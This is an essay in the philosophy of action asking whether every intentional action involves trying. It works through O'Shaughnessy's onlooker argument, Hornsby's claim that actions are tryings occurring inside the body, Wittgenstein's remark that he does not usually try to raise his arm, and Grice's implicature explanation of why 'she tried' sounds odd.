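# Does Every Intentional Action Involve Trying?

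## What is being asked, and which claims have to be kept apart?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. One of its standing disputes is whether every intentional action involves trying. Suppose Mary comes home after dark and flicks the switch by the door, and the light comes on. She meant to turn it on, had no doubt that she would, and needed no effort to do it. Did she try to turn on the light?

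Many people will want to answer that she didn't try, she just did it. A number of philosophers answer that she tried and succeeded, and that the same is true of everything anyone does on purpose. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) reports wide agreement on part of this second answer, namely that a person can try to do something while knowing that she will succeed. Whether a person always tries when she does something on purpose is a separate question.

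Kirk Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, thinks this question is about little more than the word "try", since speakers could use it more or less strictly without changing our understanding of human agency. But some philosophers have drawn conclusions about action itself from the claim that people always try. They infer that every action is an event of trying, and from this that actions take place inside the body. Each inference needs its own argument.

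### What "try" means here

When followed by a noun or an "-ing" word, "try" means something like "sample" or "test", as when people try figs, swimming, marriage or a new diet. It has a different meaning when followed by an infinitive, as when people try to open the door, to run a marathon or to stop smoking. Only the infinitive use matters to the dispute about Mary, but the two are easy to confuse, and Ludwig accuses the philosopher Gilbert Harman of doing so. Harman held that someone can try, as a test, to defeat a power plant's security system without intending to defeat it. Ludwig argues that the tester tries the system (noun) by trying to defeat it (infinitive), and that only the infinitive use implies an intention to defeat it. In 1983, O. R. Jones argued from the testing use that the infinitive use also implies uncertainty about success, which would mean that Mary did not try.

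Trying also differs from effort, although everyday speech often treats them as the same. "I can beat him at tennis without even trying" means without exerting myself. Holguín and Lederman accept such remarks and leave open two explanations: "try" may have a single meaning, with the idea of effort coming from the conversational context, or its meaning may vary with context and sometimes be "try hard". Either way, they argue, "try" has a use that doesn't require effort. Someone who knows that she can raise her arm effortlessly usually also knows that if she tried to raise it she would succeed, whether or not she put any effort into it. That is hard to make sense of if effortless trying is impossible. This is a good argument that effortless trying is possible, but it leaves open whether people who act without effort are always trying.

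### Two forms of the ubiquity thesis

The ubiquity thesis is the view that every intentional action involves trying, and it has two forms. On the general form, anyone who does something intentionally is trying to do something, though not necessarily that same thing. On the matching form, they are trying to do that very thing, so if Mary φ-s intentionally, she is trying to φ. The matching form entails the general form, but not vice versa.

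Mary moved her finger, flicked the switch, turned on the light and lit up the hall, all on purpose. The general form requires only one try, so her case fits it if she was trying to light up the hall. The matching form requires a true report of trying for each of the four things she did, including "she tried to flick the switch" and "she tried to move her finger".

Donald Davidson, whose essays from the 1960s and 1970s shaped much of this field, described nearly the same case in a passage that Ludwig quotes. Davidson tries to turn on the light by flicking the switch, but he simply flicks the switch, without trying to. Perhaps the flicking is sometimes an attempt too, but then it consists of something he can do without trying, such as moving his hand. If that is the right description of Mary, she fits the general form and is a counterexample to the matching form. Ludwig objects that people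 can try to make even the simplest movements, for instance when somebody is holding their arm down. This shows that simple movements leave room for trying, but it doesn't settle whether Mary, whose finger moved without difficulty, was trying to move it. Holguín and Lederman are willing to restrict the matching form for another reason, involving side effects that a person foresees but does not want.

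The main positions on the thesis come from a fairly small group of philosophers. Wittgenstein remarked in the *Philosophical Investigations* that when he raised his arm he did not usually try to raise it. Later critics turned this remark into a doubt-or-difficulty condition, on which "she tried" is true only if success was uncertain or took special effort. H. P. Grice attributed the oddness of "she tried" in easy cases to conversational implicature, which is what a remark suggests because of how people cooperate in conversation, rather than what its words mean. Brian O'Shaughnessy held that people try whenever they move their bodies on purpose, and compared trying to the pineal gland, where Descartes thought mind and body met. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Actions* (1980), agreed that trying is always present and added that actions are tries. Ludwig reads "she tried to open the door" as shorthand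 for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". David-Hillel Ruben (2016), in *A conditional theory of trying*, analyses the same sentence as a conditional, roughly that she would have opened the door intentionally if nothing had prevented her.

### Are there such things as tryings?

If Mary tried, it seems a short step to say that there was an event, her trying, which philosophers call "a trying". An event in this sense is a particular occurrence with a time, a place, causes and effects, like a battle or a sneeze. Most philosophers since Davidson have counted actions as events, though some now prefer to call them processes. One of Davidson's reasons was that treating actions as events explains why some sentences about actions follow from others. For example, "Donald buttered the toast" follows from "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight". The Stanford Encyclopedia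 of Philosophy's *Action* sets out Davidson's explanation that both sentences mean there was a buttering, and the longer one adds where and when it happened, so the shorter one follows when those details are dropped.

Ruben (2022), in *Reply to ‘attempts’*, denies that "he tried to open the door suddenly" works in the same way, with a trying that was sudden. Yet Ruben accepts the ubiquity thesis, at least in its general form, and so holds both that people are trying to do something whenever they act and that there are no tryings. These claims are consistent, because "she tried" may be true on account of what she would have done, or on account of something else she did and her purpose in doing it. Such accounts are deflationary, since they let "she tried" be true without any special event or process of trying. Helen Steward, reviewing Ruben's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concedes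 that only philosophers of action ever speak of "tryings" and that this is some, though not conclusive, evidence against the existence of tryings.

### Is a successful try the same event as the action?

Suppose that there are events of trying. Hornsby's identity claim is that every action is such an event, so when Mary succeeds in turning on the light, her trying to turn it on and her turning it on are one event. The two phrases could pick out the same event because, on a view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Davidson made standard, one action can be described in many ways.

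In Davidson's version of the light-switch story, which Ferrero quotes, a man flips the switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The action is intentional under the first three but not the fourth. Anscombe's example was a man working a pump handle to send poisoned water to a house. His moving of his hands, his pumping and his poisoning of the inhabitants are one action. Hornsby prefers to make the point by separating actions from things done. When Mary turns on the light by flipping the switch, she does two things, but there is only one action. This distinction is useful because the ubiquity thesis concerns the things people do, while the identity claim concerns the events.

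Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim rejected this way of counting actions. They individuated actions by their properties, so that moving one's hands and poisoning someone are two actions. On their view, a man who pumps at noon while smiling performs at least three pumpings, which is hard to believe. Anscombe compared this to treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men. But her own view, that there is only one action, has an awkward consequence too. The man moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so if the moving was the poisoning, it seems to have happened before itself. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but none is generally accepted. The identity claim depends on something close to the Anscombe–Davidson view, since on Goldman's view trying to turn on a light and turning it on would be different events simply because they exemplify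 different properties.

Reports of trying are sensitive to description in much the way that "intentionally" is. A man who is trying to intimidate somebody who talks back to him need not be trying to intimidate a Harvard professor, Ludwig points out, even if a professor is who it is. Likewise, the man at the switch was trying to turn on the light and was not trying to alert the prowler, although he did both in one action. So the gap between the general and matching forms remains even for someone who thinks that Mary performed only one action in the hall. (People can be laxer than this. Holguín and Lederman imagine an uncle at the zoo shouting that a bear is trying to eat his niece's smartphone, and nobody takes him to credit the bear with the concept of a smartphone.)

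The notion of a basic action also bears on the identity claim. A basic action is something a person does without doing it by doing something else, and the usual example is moving a finger in the ordinary way. Mary turned on the light by flicking the switch, and flicked the switch by moving her finger. If she could do each thing only by first doing another, she could never begin, so most philosophers have concluded that there must be basic actions. Some philosophers have objected to the usual example because they think people move their fingers by trying to move them, so that only tries are basic. This objection works only if trying to move a finger is something other than moving it.

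The identity claim does not follow from the existence of tryings. In an early paper (1973), O'Shaughnessy held that tryings are events and that they are components of actions such as raising an arm. On that view, Mary's trying is only a part of her action and so is not identical with it.

### Do actions take place inside the body?

Hornsby also claimed in her 1980 book that all actions occur inside the body. Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, notes that Hornsby called this the book's principal thesis, and suspects that it has put readers off the rest.

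Understanding the claim requires a distinction Hornsby drew at the outset between two senses of "move". If Alf moved the plate, then the plate moved. The first "moved" is transitive and describes what Alf did, while the second is intransitive and describes what the plate did. "Shake" and "boil" also have both uses. "The movement of Mary's finger" could therefore mean Mary's moving her finger or the finger's moving. Nobody would answer "What did Mary do?" with "her finger moved", so if her action is a bodily movement at all, it is her moving the finger. In 1980 Hornsby treated the finger's moving as an effect of that action, which she located inside Mary. On this view, onlookers would see the finger go down but would not, strictly speaking, see Mary move it.

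Steward accepts that actions are tryings but argues that none of them occurs inside the body, so the identity claim can stand without the claim about location. Timothy Cleveland, in *Trying and Mental Causation*, agrees that people try whenever they act but holds that the trying is not hidden in ordinary cases. On his view, a runner's trying to steal second base just is his running there. Ruben (2018), in *The Metaphysics of Action*, departs furthest from Hornsby by locating many actions well outside the agent's body, so that a person's opening of a door happens where the door opens. Hornsby (2012) herself, in *Actions and Activity*, calls the conclusion that actions occur inside the body problematic because it seems to make them invisible.

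### Trying and the attribution of aims

Now suppose the bulb is dead. Mary flicks the switch and the hall stays dark. "She turned on the light" is false, and "she flicked the switch" is true but leaves out her aim, which "she was trying to turn on the light" states. That sentence would be just as informative to someone in the next room who heard the click but couldn't see whether the light came on, because "she tried to turn on the light" entails neither that she turned it on nor that she didn't. Ludwig thinks the main use of "try" is to state the aim of what someone did without saying whether she achieved it. Other people need to know her aim if they want to help, get in the way, or judge what she did.

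How widely we can use "trying" to describe a person's aim depends on the ubiquity thesis, which holds that people try whenever they act intentionally. If trying instead requires doubt or difficulty, an observer who says that Mary was trying to turn on the light makes a claim about obstacles as well as her aim, and may be right about the aim but wrong about the obstacles. If the ubiquity thesis is true, the observer can ask what Mary was trying to do before knowing whether anything stood in her way. The answer may still not show what she wanted or intended. Ludwig holds that anyone who tries to do something intends to do it, but Holguín and Lederman argue that a person can try to do something that she neither intends nor wants to achieve.

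## Why think that people try even when success is easy?

O'Shaughnessy gave the main argument for the ubiquity thesis in 1973. It builds on the undisputed point that a person can try to do something, succeed, and find that it was no trouble. Faulkner (2014), in *Really Trying or Merely Trying*, quotes one of O'Shaughnessy's cases, in which a man believes, without being certain, that his arm is paralysed. He tries to raise it and, to his surprise, it goes up. Wittgenstein's followers can accept this case because the man had doubts. O'Shaughnessy then considered a case in which the agent has no doubts but someone watching does.

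Suppose Mary's neighbour Tom is outside when she comes home. He has read a notice that the power company will cut power to the street at six, and he doesn't know that the company has postponed the work. He sees Mary go into her dark hall and tells his wife, "It won't work, but she'll at least try to turn on the light." Mary, who never saw the notice, flicks the switch and the light comes on. The argument runs as follows.

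1. Tom has good reason to expect Mary to fail, and says that she will at least try to turn on the light.
2. Mary turns on the light, easily and on purpose.
3. Tom's remark was true. He was wrong about the power, but she did try.
4. Tom's doubts changed nothing in Mary, who would have thought and done the same without him.
5. So Mary would have tried to turn on the light even if nobody had doubted that she could.
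6. For anything that anyone does intentionally, there could be an onlooker like Tom.
7. So whoever does a thing intentionally tries to do it.

This conclusion is the matching form of the thesis, since Mary tried to do the very thing the onlooker had doubts about. The argument also works for the smaller things she did. Someone who thinks the switch has jammed can say that she will at least try to flick it, and someone who thinks the cold has numbed her hands can say that she will at least try to move her finger. If those remarks are true, Davidson was wrong to say that he simply flicks the switch. The argument does not extend to unwanted side effects. If a man drills into a wall at seven in the morning, knowing that the noise will wake the neighbours, an onlooker who believes the neighbours are away won't say "at least he'll try to wake them".

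In *The Will*, O'Shaughnessy uses this conclusion to argue that there are acts of will in voluntary actions of all kinds. Cleveland points out that getting there from ordinary talk of trying requires two claims: that people try whenever they act, and that "trying" refers to a special event that gives rise to bodily movements. Without the first, facts about trying would not hold for all action, and without the second they would be trivial. The onlooker argument supports only the first, because Tom was talking about Mary and the light, and his remark could be true whatever was going on in her brain.

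### Could there always be an onlooker?

O'Shaughnessy defends step 6 by arguing that nobody can ever rule out a freak failure, because no situation "bears a charmed life". In his view, this "special brand of uncertainty hanging like a question mark over everything" gives trying a permanent place in intentional action. *Are you trying?*, an essay mainly about expert performers, quotes the passage.

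This can easily be read as a direct argument against Wittgenstein: trying requires uncertainty, everything is uncertain, so people are always trying. The essay accepts that freak failures can happen but questions whether that is any reason to think that everything we do involves trying. The objection is a good one if the argument is read this way. When critics of the thesis say that trying requires doubt, they mean the sort of doubt that distinguishes forcing a stuck door from opening an ordinary one. They can hardly have meant that the remotest chance of failure is enough, because then their condition would exclude nothing.

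The premise better supports the claim that an onlooker is always possible. Bulbs blow, switches jam and hands go numb, so somebody could always have evidence that one of these things was about to happen. But the argument may not require a real chance of failure. It may need only misleading evidence of failure, which is easier to come by. Tom's evidence was misleading, and he would have been just as reasonable if the power supply could not have failed, so long as he had read the same notice.

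The argument is harder to apply to some mental actions, such as Faulkner's examples of imagining raising one's arm and entertaining a proposition. Distraction may keep a person from trying to imagine raising her arm, but if she does try, she imagines it. An onlooker who said "she won't manage to imagine it, but she'll at least try" would seem confused about imagining. O'Shaughnessy himself later made an exception for some mental acts. Ludwig reports that in 2009 O'Shaughnessy still held that trying precedes every bodily action, but denied that talking to oneself involves trying, because it has no product distinct from the act. So the argument probably supports a claim about bodily actions better than a claim about all intentional actions.

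Hornsby uses the argument more cautiously, for a conclusion that is weaker than the one O'Shaughnessy hoped to prove but easier to defend. In a passage quoted in *Are you trying?*, she writes that we can "often" imagine an onlooker of this kind, and that this should persuade us, "defeasibly perhaps", that trying is integral to doing something intentionally. Her version doesn't require an onlooker for every action, but it does assume that the actions for which we can imagine one don't differ in any relevant way from the rest. If Mary tried to turn on the light when Tom was watching, and turning on a light is nothing special, then people who butter toast are presumably trying to butter it. A relevant difference would defeat the argument for the class of actions that had it, and talking to oneself may be an example.

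### Is the onlooker's remark true?

The more serious problem is with step 3. Ludwig objects that an onlooker can have good reason to say something false. Someone who reads a station clock that stopped an hour ago has good reason to say "it's ten o'clock", but it is eleven. Tom likewise had good reason to say that Mary would try. But suppose that "she'll try" means, in part, that there is some obstacle or some real doubt about success. Then Tom's remark was false, because the power was on and Mary had no difficulty. We can't infer that his remark was true from the fact that it was reasonable, unless we have already assumed that "try" has no such meaning.

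According to Candlish and Wilson (1988), in *Moving*, O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby both distinguish the conditions under which "she tried" is true from the conditions under which someone may properly assert it, and both give priority to the first. This lets them discount the fact that nobody who knew the power was on would have said that Mary was trying. (Grice's explanation is that such a speaker would be saying less than she knew.) But the distinction also applies to Tom, since his being in a position to say "she'll try" is a fact about what someone may properly assert. If the silence of well-informed people doesn't show that "she tried" is false, it is unclear why a badly informed person's remark should show that it is true.

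So a defender of the argument needs other evidence that Tom's remark was true. The man at the station takes back "it's ten o'clock" when he learns about the clock. When the light comes on, Tom has to take back "it won't work", but he doesn't seem to have to take back "she'll at least try". He could say "well, she tried, and it worked", and his wife would have no reason to correct him, even if she had known about the postponement all along. This is some evidence for step 3.

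Ludwig's own example suggests otherwise. On a Saturday morning he decides to lie in bed for an extra half hour, and does so. Ludwig thinks most competent speakers would not say that he was trying to lie in bed unless he had some compulsion to struggle against. Now suppose that someone wrongly believes he has a compulsion to get up and be at work by eight every morning. She reasonably says that he is trying to have a lie-in, but Ludwig finds it very strange to say that she knows this. If she learned that he had no such compulsion, she would probably take her remark back, because she had thought he was fighting the urge to get up.

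This is a problem for the matching form, because Ludwig stayed in bed intentionally. It may also be a problem for the general form, depending on why he stayed there. If he wanted more rest, we can naturally say that he was trying to get some, which is all the general form requires. If he stayed in bed for its own sake, he may not have been trying to do anything.

There are at least two replies. First, Ludwig asks whether the observer *knows* that he is trying, and she could fail to know this even if it were true. Her belief depends on a false belief about a compulsion, and beliefs formed that way don't usually count as knowledge. (Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is.) Tom is in a better position because he believes that Mary will try on the basis of seeing her walk into a dark hall. His mistake about the power only explains why he said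 "try to turn on the light" instead of "turn on the light".

The second reply is that Tom is wrong about the electricity but right about Mary, whereas Ludwig's observer is wrong about Ludwig himself. She imagines him resisting an urge he doesn't have, and we naturally hear "he is trying to lie in bed" as a report of that struggle. To remove this mistake, suppose she believes instead that his building will have a fire drill at ten past eight, and says "he'll at least try to have his extra half hour". In fact the drill is next week, and he lies undisturbed until half past. This remark sounds much better than the original, and it isn't obvious that she would have to withdraw it. So perhaps the argument should use only onlookers who are right about the agent's state of mind and wrong about something else. Readers who still find the remark false, knowing there was no drill, will not accept this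 repair, and they have a reason to reject step 3 altogether.

Ludwig thinks the matter is unsettled and suggests that "try" may have two uses, only one of which has a doubt-or-difficulty condition. His reluctance to say that the man in bed was trying to lie in is a little awkward for his account, on which "he tried to lie in" is short for "he did something with the intention of lying in". The man was certainly doing something with that intention, if only lying there, so the account implies that he was trying. To avoid this result, Ludwig would have to add a doubt-or-difficulty condition, and he leaves open whether to do so.

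A critic could also grant that Tom spoke truly and reject step 5. If Tom says that Mary's keys might be in her car, he may be right, given what he knows, although Mary could not truly say the same with the keys in her hand. Perhaps "she'll try" similarly means that failure is possible as far as the speaker knows. It could then be true when Tom says it and false when his better-informed wife says it. Whether "Mary tried" is true would also depend on who says it, so it would be irrelevant that Tom's doubts made no difference to Mary.

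One reply is that "try" and "might" work differently. Tom's wife can tell him afterwards "you were right that she'd try", but Mary would not tell him "you were right that my keys might be in the car". Another reply uses a hypothesis that Holguín and Lederman find attractive but don't rely on. On this hypothesis, what counts as trying varies with context, but "try" has a weakest reading, which applies whenever any stronger reading does. They call what it describes "pure trying". If this is right, and Tom spoke truly in his own context, then Mary tried in the weakest sense, whatever his wife could properly have said. The onlooker argument would then show that people always try in this weak sense, which is all that most defenders of the thesis want.

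### Danto's telephone call

Another argument for the thesis compares successes with failures. *Are you trying?* quotes a 1966 example from Arthur Danto, which Hornsby cites with approval. Danto dials Jones's number and doesn't get through. He says he will try again, meaning that he will dial the number again. If he reaches Jones this time, he has succeeded, although he did nothing different. The first call was evidently a try, or it would make no sense to speak of trying again. Since he did the same thing the second time, the second call was a try too.

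The example shows that trying is still trying when it succeeds, but as it stands, it doesn't show that people try when success is easy. Jones might have been out or the line might have been busy, and by the second call Danto had already failed once. Both calls therefore meet the doubt-or-difficulty condition, and Wittgenstein could have agreed with everything Danto said about them.

But the same reasoning applies when the agent has no doubts. On the evening when the bulb was dead, Mary flicked the switch and the hall stayed dark, but she was trying to turn on the light. The next evening, after somebody had replaced the bulb, she flicked the switch in the same way and with the same confidence. If she was trying on the first evening and did nothing different on the second, it seems she was trying on the second as well.

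A critic can answer that a dead bulb is an obstacle, so Mary was trying on the first evening and not on the second. Whether she was trying would then depend on the state of the bulb. This isn't absurd, since whether she turned on the light also depends on the bulb, and "she did nothing different" is true only of her own part in what happened. But even someone who knew everything about Mary's thoughts and movements would have to check the bulb before saying whether she was trying to turn on the light, and so would Mary. People don't ordinarily think they need to inspect the equipment to find out what they are trying to do, and this seems a better reason to accept the thesis than anything in the telephone case.

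This argument, too, supports the matching form, but only for things that a person could have failed to do even if she had done her own part in the same way. Turning on a light and reaching someone by telephone are clearly such things. A person could fail to move her finger because of unexpected paralysis, but philosophers disagree about what her part would be in that case.

*Are you trying?* raises a different doubt, about whether the unsuccessful call was a try at all. Suppose your spouse has asked you to call Jones, your son's teacher, today to apologise for not helping at a cupcake sale. You call once and nobody answers. "You didn't even try," your spouse complains. You could reply "true, but I wasn't motivated" or "yes I did, but not very hard". The essay leaves open whether there is any way to tell which reply is correct.

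Probably both are, because they use "try" differently. In a similar example from Holguín and Lederman, someone promises a friend that she will try to climb Everest, trains hard, buys plane tickets to Nepal, and then has to cancel because of a pandemic. If a stranger asks whether she has ever tried to climb Everest, it would be misleading to say yes, but if her friend asks "Did you even try?", she can truthfully say that she did. How much a person has to do before we say that she tried seems to depend on why we are asking, and a spouse who wanted the apology delivered may reasonably expect more than one call. But it would be strange to conclude that the caller was not trying to reach Jones in any sense, since it is hard to see what else he was doing when he dialled the number.

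### Knowing that one can

Holguín and Lederman use the argument from ability, which relies on neither onlookers nor failures, to show that trying needn't take effort. They also use it against the claim that trying requires doubt. A woman sitting in a chair with her arms free knows that she can raise her right arm, and this often includes knowing that she would succeed if she tried.

Suppose that trying did require doubt or difficulty. Then the woman in the chair would try to raise her arm only in unusual situations, where someone was holding it down, it had gone numb, or she at least suspected something of the kind. She knows that she can raise a free and healthy arm, but that gives her little reason to expect success in those situations, so she should not be confident that she would succeed if she tried. Yet she is rightly confident of this, so she must be thinking of the ordinary situation,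 in which she tries and the arm goes up without any trouble.

A critic might say that "if I tried" is only a loose way of saying "if I chose to". She would then still know what she does about her arm, but that knowledge would imply nothing about trying. This reading is possible, but the sentence sounds natural as it is, so the only obvious motive for reinterpreting it is to save the doubt-or-difficulty condition.

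Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes neither form of the ubiquity thesis, because it concerns only what would happen if she tried. Similarly, I might know that I would get a jar open if I used my left hand, and then open it with my right. Holguín and Lederman deny that people try to do everything they do. Their examples include a tired parent who tries to stay calm and flies into a rage, and a pacifist whose speech against a revolution starts a war. These examples show that the thesis has to be about intentional action. They are not counterexamples to it, because the parent does not intentionally fly into a rage and the pacifist does not intentionally start a war.

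The argument from ability still helps O'Shaughnessy with step 3. The reason to think Tom's remark was false was that trying might require an obstacle or a doubt, and there was neither when Mary reached for the switch. But if "try" has an ordinary use that requires neither, Tom's remark can be true in that use even though the power was on.

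## If it sounds odd to say "she tried", is it false?

Nobody who watched Mary come home and turn on the light on an ordinary evening would say "She tried to turn on the light." O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby think the sentence would still be true, so they need another explanation for why it sounds odd. Their opponents think it sounds odd because it isn't true.

### Wittgenstein's remark

Wittgenstein writes in §622 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." That is the whole section, and he gives no argument for the claim, but the sections around it make its purpose fairly clear. In §621 he notes that when he raises his arm, his arm goes up, and asks what is left over if he subtracts the second fact from the first. If he doesn't usually try to raise his arm, then trying can't be what distinguishes raising it from its going up, though that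 is a tempting answer.

In §623 Wittgenstein imagines someone saying that he will get to a certain house at all costs, and asks whether he can try at all costs to get there if there is no difficulty about it. Presumably he can't, but the phrase "at all costs" itself implies difficulty, so the example doesn't show that "try" does too.

Wittgenstein's earlier discussion of recognition in §602 is more helpful. If someone asked him whether he recognised his desk when he came into his room this morning, he writes, he would say "Certainly!" Yet he thinks it would be misleading to say that an act of recognition had taken place, since the desk just didn't seem strange. He could have treated trying the same way, saying that Mary certainly tried to turn on the light but that there was no act of trying. That would have dealt with the tempting answer to §621, and it is close to the deflationary accounts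 that Ludwig and Ruben later gave. Wittgenstein instead denied that he usually tries at all, which seems a stronger claim than he needed.

### The case for a doubt-or-difficulty condition

Peter Heath (1971), Jones (in *Trying*, 1983) and J. F. M. Hunter (1987) developed this stronger claim. As Ludwig describes their view, we say that someone is trying to place her action in a context where her chances are uncertain, something is in her way, or she has to make an effort that is hard to keep up. On this view, if none of these conditions holds, she isn't trying.

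How people talk is the obvious evidence that some intentional actions don't involve trying. In *Are you trying?*, Barbara Montero gives the example of someone who toasts a bagel every morning. Slicing the bagel in two involves trying, but it would be odd to say that he tries to toast it. Some words clearly do require difficulty, such as "struggle". "Mary struggled to turn on the light" also sounds wrong if she did it easily, and nobody defends it as true but misleading, because she didn't struggle. "Try" might work the same way, so anyone who thinks that people always try when they act intentionally should be able to point to a difference between the two words.

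Jones's argument starts from the other meaning of "try", which is to test. The two meanings often apply together, as when someone tries a door by trying to open it, to find out whether it is locked. A test has a point only if the result is in some doubt, and Jones concludes that saying someone tried to do something also implies uncertainty. Many actions involve no uncertainty, so in this argument they involve no trying, and trying can't be a special event that accompanies every action.

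This isn't very convincing as it stands. Mary flicks the switch to get light, not to find out whether the switch works, and two related meanings of a word needn't share all their conditions. It also matters whether the implication Jones has found is part of what "she tried" means, because Grice agreed that the phrase normally implies some doubt or difficulty and denied only that this is part of its meaning.

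Hunter's argument is about what kind of word "try" is. We assume that it is "an action-recording word", he wrote, and then we wonder which action it records. In his view it records none. He pointed out that although a person can try to start her car, she can't try to try to start it. (Holguín and Lederman disagree. They hold that whoever tries to do something also tries to try to do it.)

If Hunter is right, there is a way to resist the onlooker argument, which relied on the fact that Tom's doubts changed nothing in Mary. That fact would be decisive if "she tried" described something going on in Mary. But "try" could be a word like "late", which relates what a person does to her circumstances. Whether a woman walking to the station is late depends on the timetable as well as on her walking, so she can become late without any change in how she walks. Still, Hunter's claim doesn't show that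 the relevant circumstances are doubt and difficulty. Ludwig agrees with him that "try" describes no special action, but thinks it mainly relates what someone did to her aim.

Schroeder (2001) argues in *The concept of trying* that saying someone tried leaves room for failure, or for the possibility of failure, and that whether an action could be a failure depends on how much the speaker knows about it. This supports the earlier suggestion that Tom's remark could be true when he makes it and false when his better-informed wife does. Schroeder thinks asking whether an action in itself involves trying is as misguided as asking whether it is intrinsically unexpected. He adds that the ubiquity thesis would make every action a failure or a possible failure, and nobody can say that of an action she has already acknowledged as a success.

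This last step assumes that the possibility of failure is part of what "try" means, but it might instead be a common reason for choosing the word.

### Grice's reply

Grice explains the oddness by a general fact about conversation, which he called the maxim of quantity. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the occasion calls for, and no more. Suppose Tom's wife asks him what Mary did when she got home, and he says "She tried to turn on the light." His wife can reason as follows.

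1. Tom could have said "She turned on the light", which is no longer and would have told me more.
2. He knows that I would like to know whether the light came on, and he is presumably being cooperative.
3. So he probably wasn't in a position to say that she turned it on.
4. So either the light didn't come on, or he doesn't know whether it did.

Tom can expect his wife to infer all this, though his words don't mean it. If he knew that the light came on, he misled her by saying less than he knew. That makes his remark a bad one, but it may still be true. Similarly, someone who ate a whole pie speaks truly but misleadingly if he says "I ate some of the pie".

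This explains why "she tried" suggests failure or doubt, but not why "she tried to turn on the light, and she succeeded" suggests difficulty, since the speaker has told us the outcome. The other half of the maxim helps explain this. "She turned on the light" would have been enough, so the hearer wonders why the speaker mentioned trying, and the most likely reason is that turning it on took some effort.

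Grice can also explain why doubt and difficulty appear in the same condition, which is puzzling on the rival view. People try to win the lottery with almost no effort and almost no hope. A weightlifter may try to lift a weight he is certain he will lift, though only with great effort. These cases have little in common except that in each, somebody has a reason to mention the trying.

But the explanation can't be used to prove the ubiquity thesis. "I ate all of the pie" is stronger than "I ate some of the pie" because nobody can eat all of a pie without eating some of it. "She turned on the light" is stronger than "she tried to turn on the light" in this way only if everyone who intentionally turns on a light has tried to, which is what the matching form says. So Grice can help people who already have grounds for the thesis explain why some of its consequences sound odd, but he doesn't provide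 those grounds.

### The president and the bagel

O'Shaughnessy gave his own example of a true sentence that sounds odd: "the president is sober this morning". Montero thinks the comparison doesn't help. The sentence about the president is odd because it suggests that he is drunk on other mornings, which would be shocking. "He tried to toast his bagel" can't be odd for the same reason, because it wouldn't be shocking to hear that on other mornings he toasts it without trying.

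Montero is right that the two sentences are odd for different reasons, and she recognises that O'Shaughnessy used the example to make another point. If someone insisted that the president had been "blind-drunk at his breakfast", it would be correct to answer that he was sober. So it must have been true that he was sober, even if nobody had any reason to say so. O'Shaughnessy thinks it would likewise be correct in some situations to say that the man tried to toast his bagel, and the onlooker argument is supposed to give examples of them.

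The example of the president therefore shows only that an odd sentence can be true. Montero reasonably asks for more. She thinks philosophers should start from common sense, and that they can reject it but should explain why it is mistaken. Grice can explain why it sounds odd to say that the man tried to toast a bagel, without relying on what happens on other mornings. Anyone who knows enough about this man's breakfast to say that he tried almost certainly knows that he succeeded.

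### Testing the suggestion

If a remark merely suggests something, the speaker can usually take the suggestion back without contradicting herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes how Grice used this test on a very similar problem about perception. Some philosophers thought that sentences like "that looks red to me" were appropriate only where someone doubted or denied that the thing was red. Grice replied that a speaker can add that she doesn't mean to imply any reason for doubt, and what she says can still be true.

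The same addition seems possible with "try". "She tried to turn on the light, and I don't mean that anybody doubted she could or that it took any effort" sounds strange, but it isn't a contradiction. Other examples sound more natural, such as "we all knew that the light would come on as soon as she tried to turn it on, and it did". By contrast, "she struggled to turn on the light, and I don't mean that it took any effort" makes no sense.

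If a word has two meanings, a speaker can add something to make clear which one she intends, and that looks much like taking back a suggestion. So the test shows only that "try" has at least one use without a doubt-or-difficulty condition, and other uses may have one.

Negation provides better evidence. If "she tried" were true only where there was doubt or difficulty, then "Mary didn't try to turn on the light" should be true and natural to say when she turned it on without either, as "Mary didn't struggle to turn on the light" is. But anyone who heard that Mary didn't try to turn on the light would think that she had left the switch alone.

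Defenders of the condition can fairly point out that people say "she didn't try, she just did it". But people also say "it isn't warm today, it's boiling", and they mean that "warm" is too weak a word, not that the temperature is low. Linguists call this metalinguistic negation. It normally needs the correction that follows it. Without "it's boiling", "it isn't warm today" means that it is cool. Similarly, without "she just did it", we take "she didn't try" to mean that she did nothing. Wittgenstein's sentence already contains a correction in its opening words, "When I raise my arm", so perhaps we can agree with the sentence only because we take him to be rejecting a weak word.

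Another test is to put "try" in an if-clause. Suppose an electrician finds a loose wire behind Mary's switch. He knows that the light still works, and warns her, "If you try to turn on that light, you'll get a shock." Mary forgets, flicks the switch without difficulty, and gets a shock as the light comes on. She can hardly complain that she turned on the light without trying, so the warning didn't apply to her. That complaint would be fair if he had said "if you struggle to turn on that light", because she didn't struggle.

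Questions are less useful. If the electrician asks "Did you try to turn on the light?", Mary should say yes, and "no" would be close to a lie. But people who ask this question usually have some doubt about the light, and on Schroeder's account that doubt may be enough to make "try" appropriate.

On the whole, these tests support Grice. The suggestion of doubt or difficulty tends to disappear where it should if it is not part of what "try" means. "Struggle", which does require difficulty, behaves differently in every case.

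### "Without even trying"

Some everyday remarks are harder for Grice to explain. A man who boasts that he can beat someone at tennis without even trying means that he can win with hardly any effort, so effort seems to be part of what "trying" means here. He still plans to play to win, and if "trying" only meant acting with that aim, he would be boasting that he can win by accident. Effort also seems to be part of the meaning in two other examples from Holguín and Lederman, the order "Actually try!" and the question whether someone taking an exam will "have to try" on the next problem or will find it as easy as the one before.

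Holguín and Lederman leave open a pragmatic explanation, on which "try" keeps its undemanding meaning throughout. The boast could be an exaggeration, like "I could beat him in my sleep", and so could the complaint "you didn't even try" to a husband who rang the teacher once. When he protests that he did ring, his wife will probably retreat to "well, you didn't try very hard". The exam question isn't an exaggeration, but people often use a general word for something more specific. "Does he drink?" is usually a question about alcohol, although "drink" doesn't mean "drink alcohol" when we say he drinks a lot of water.

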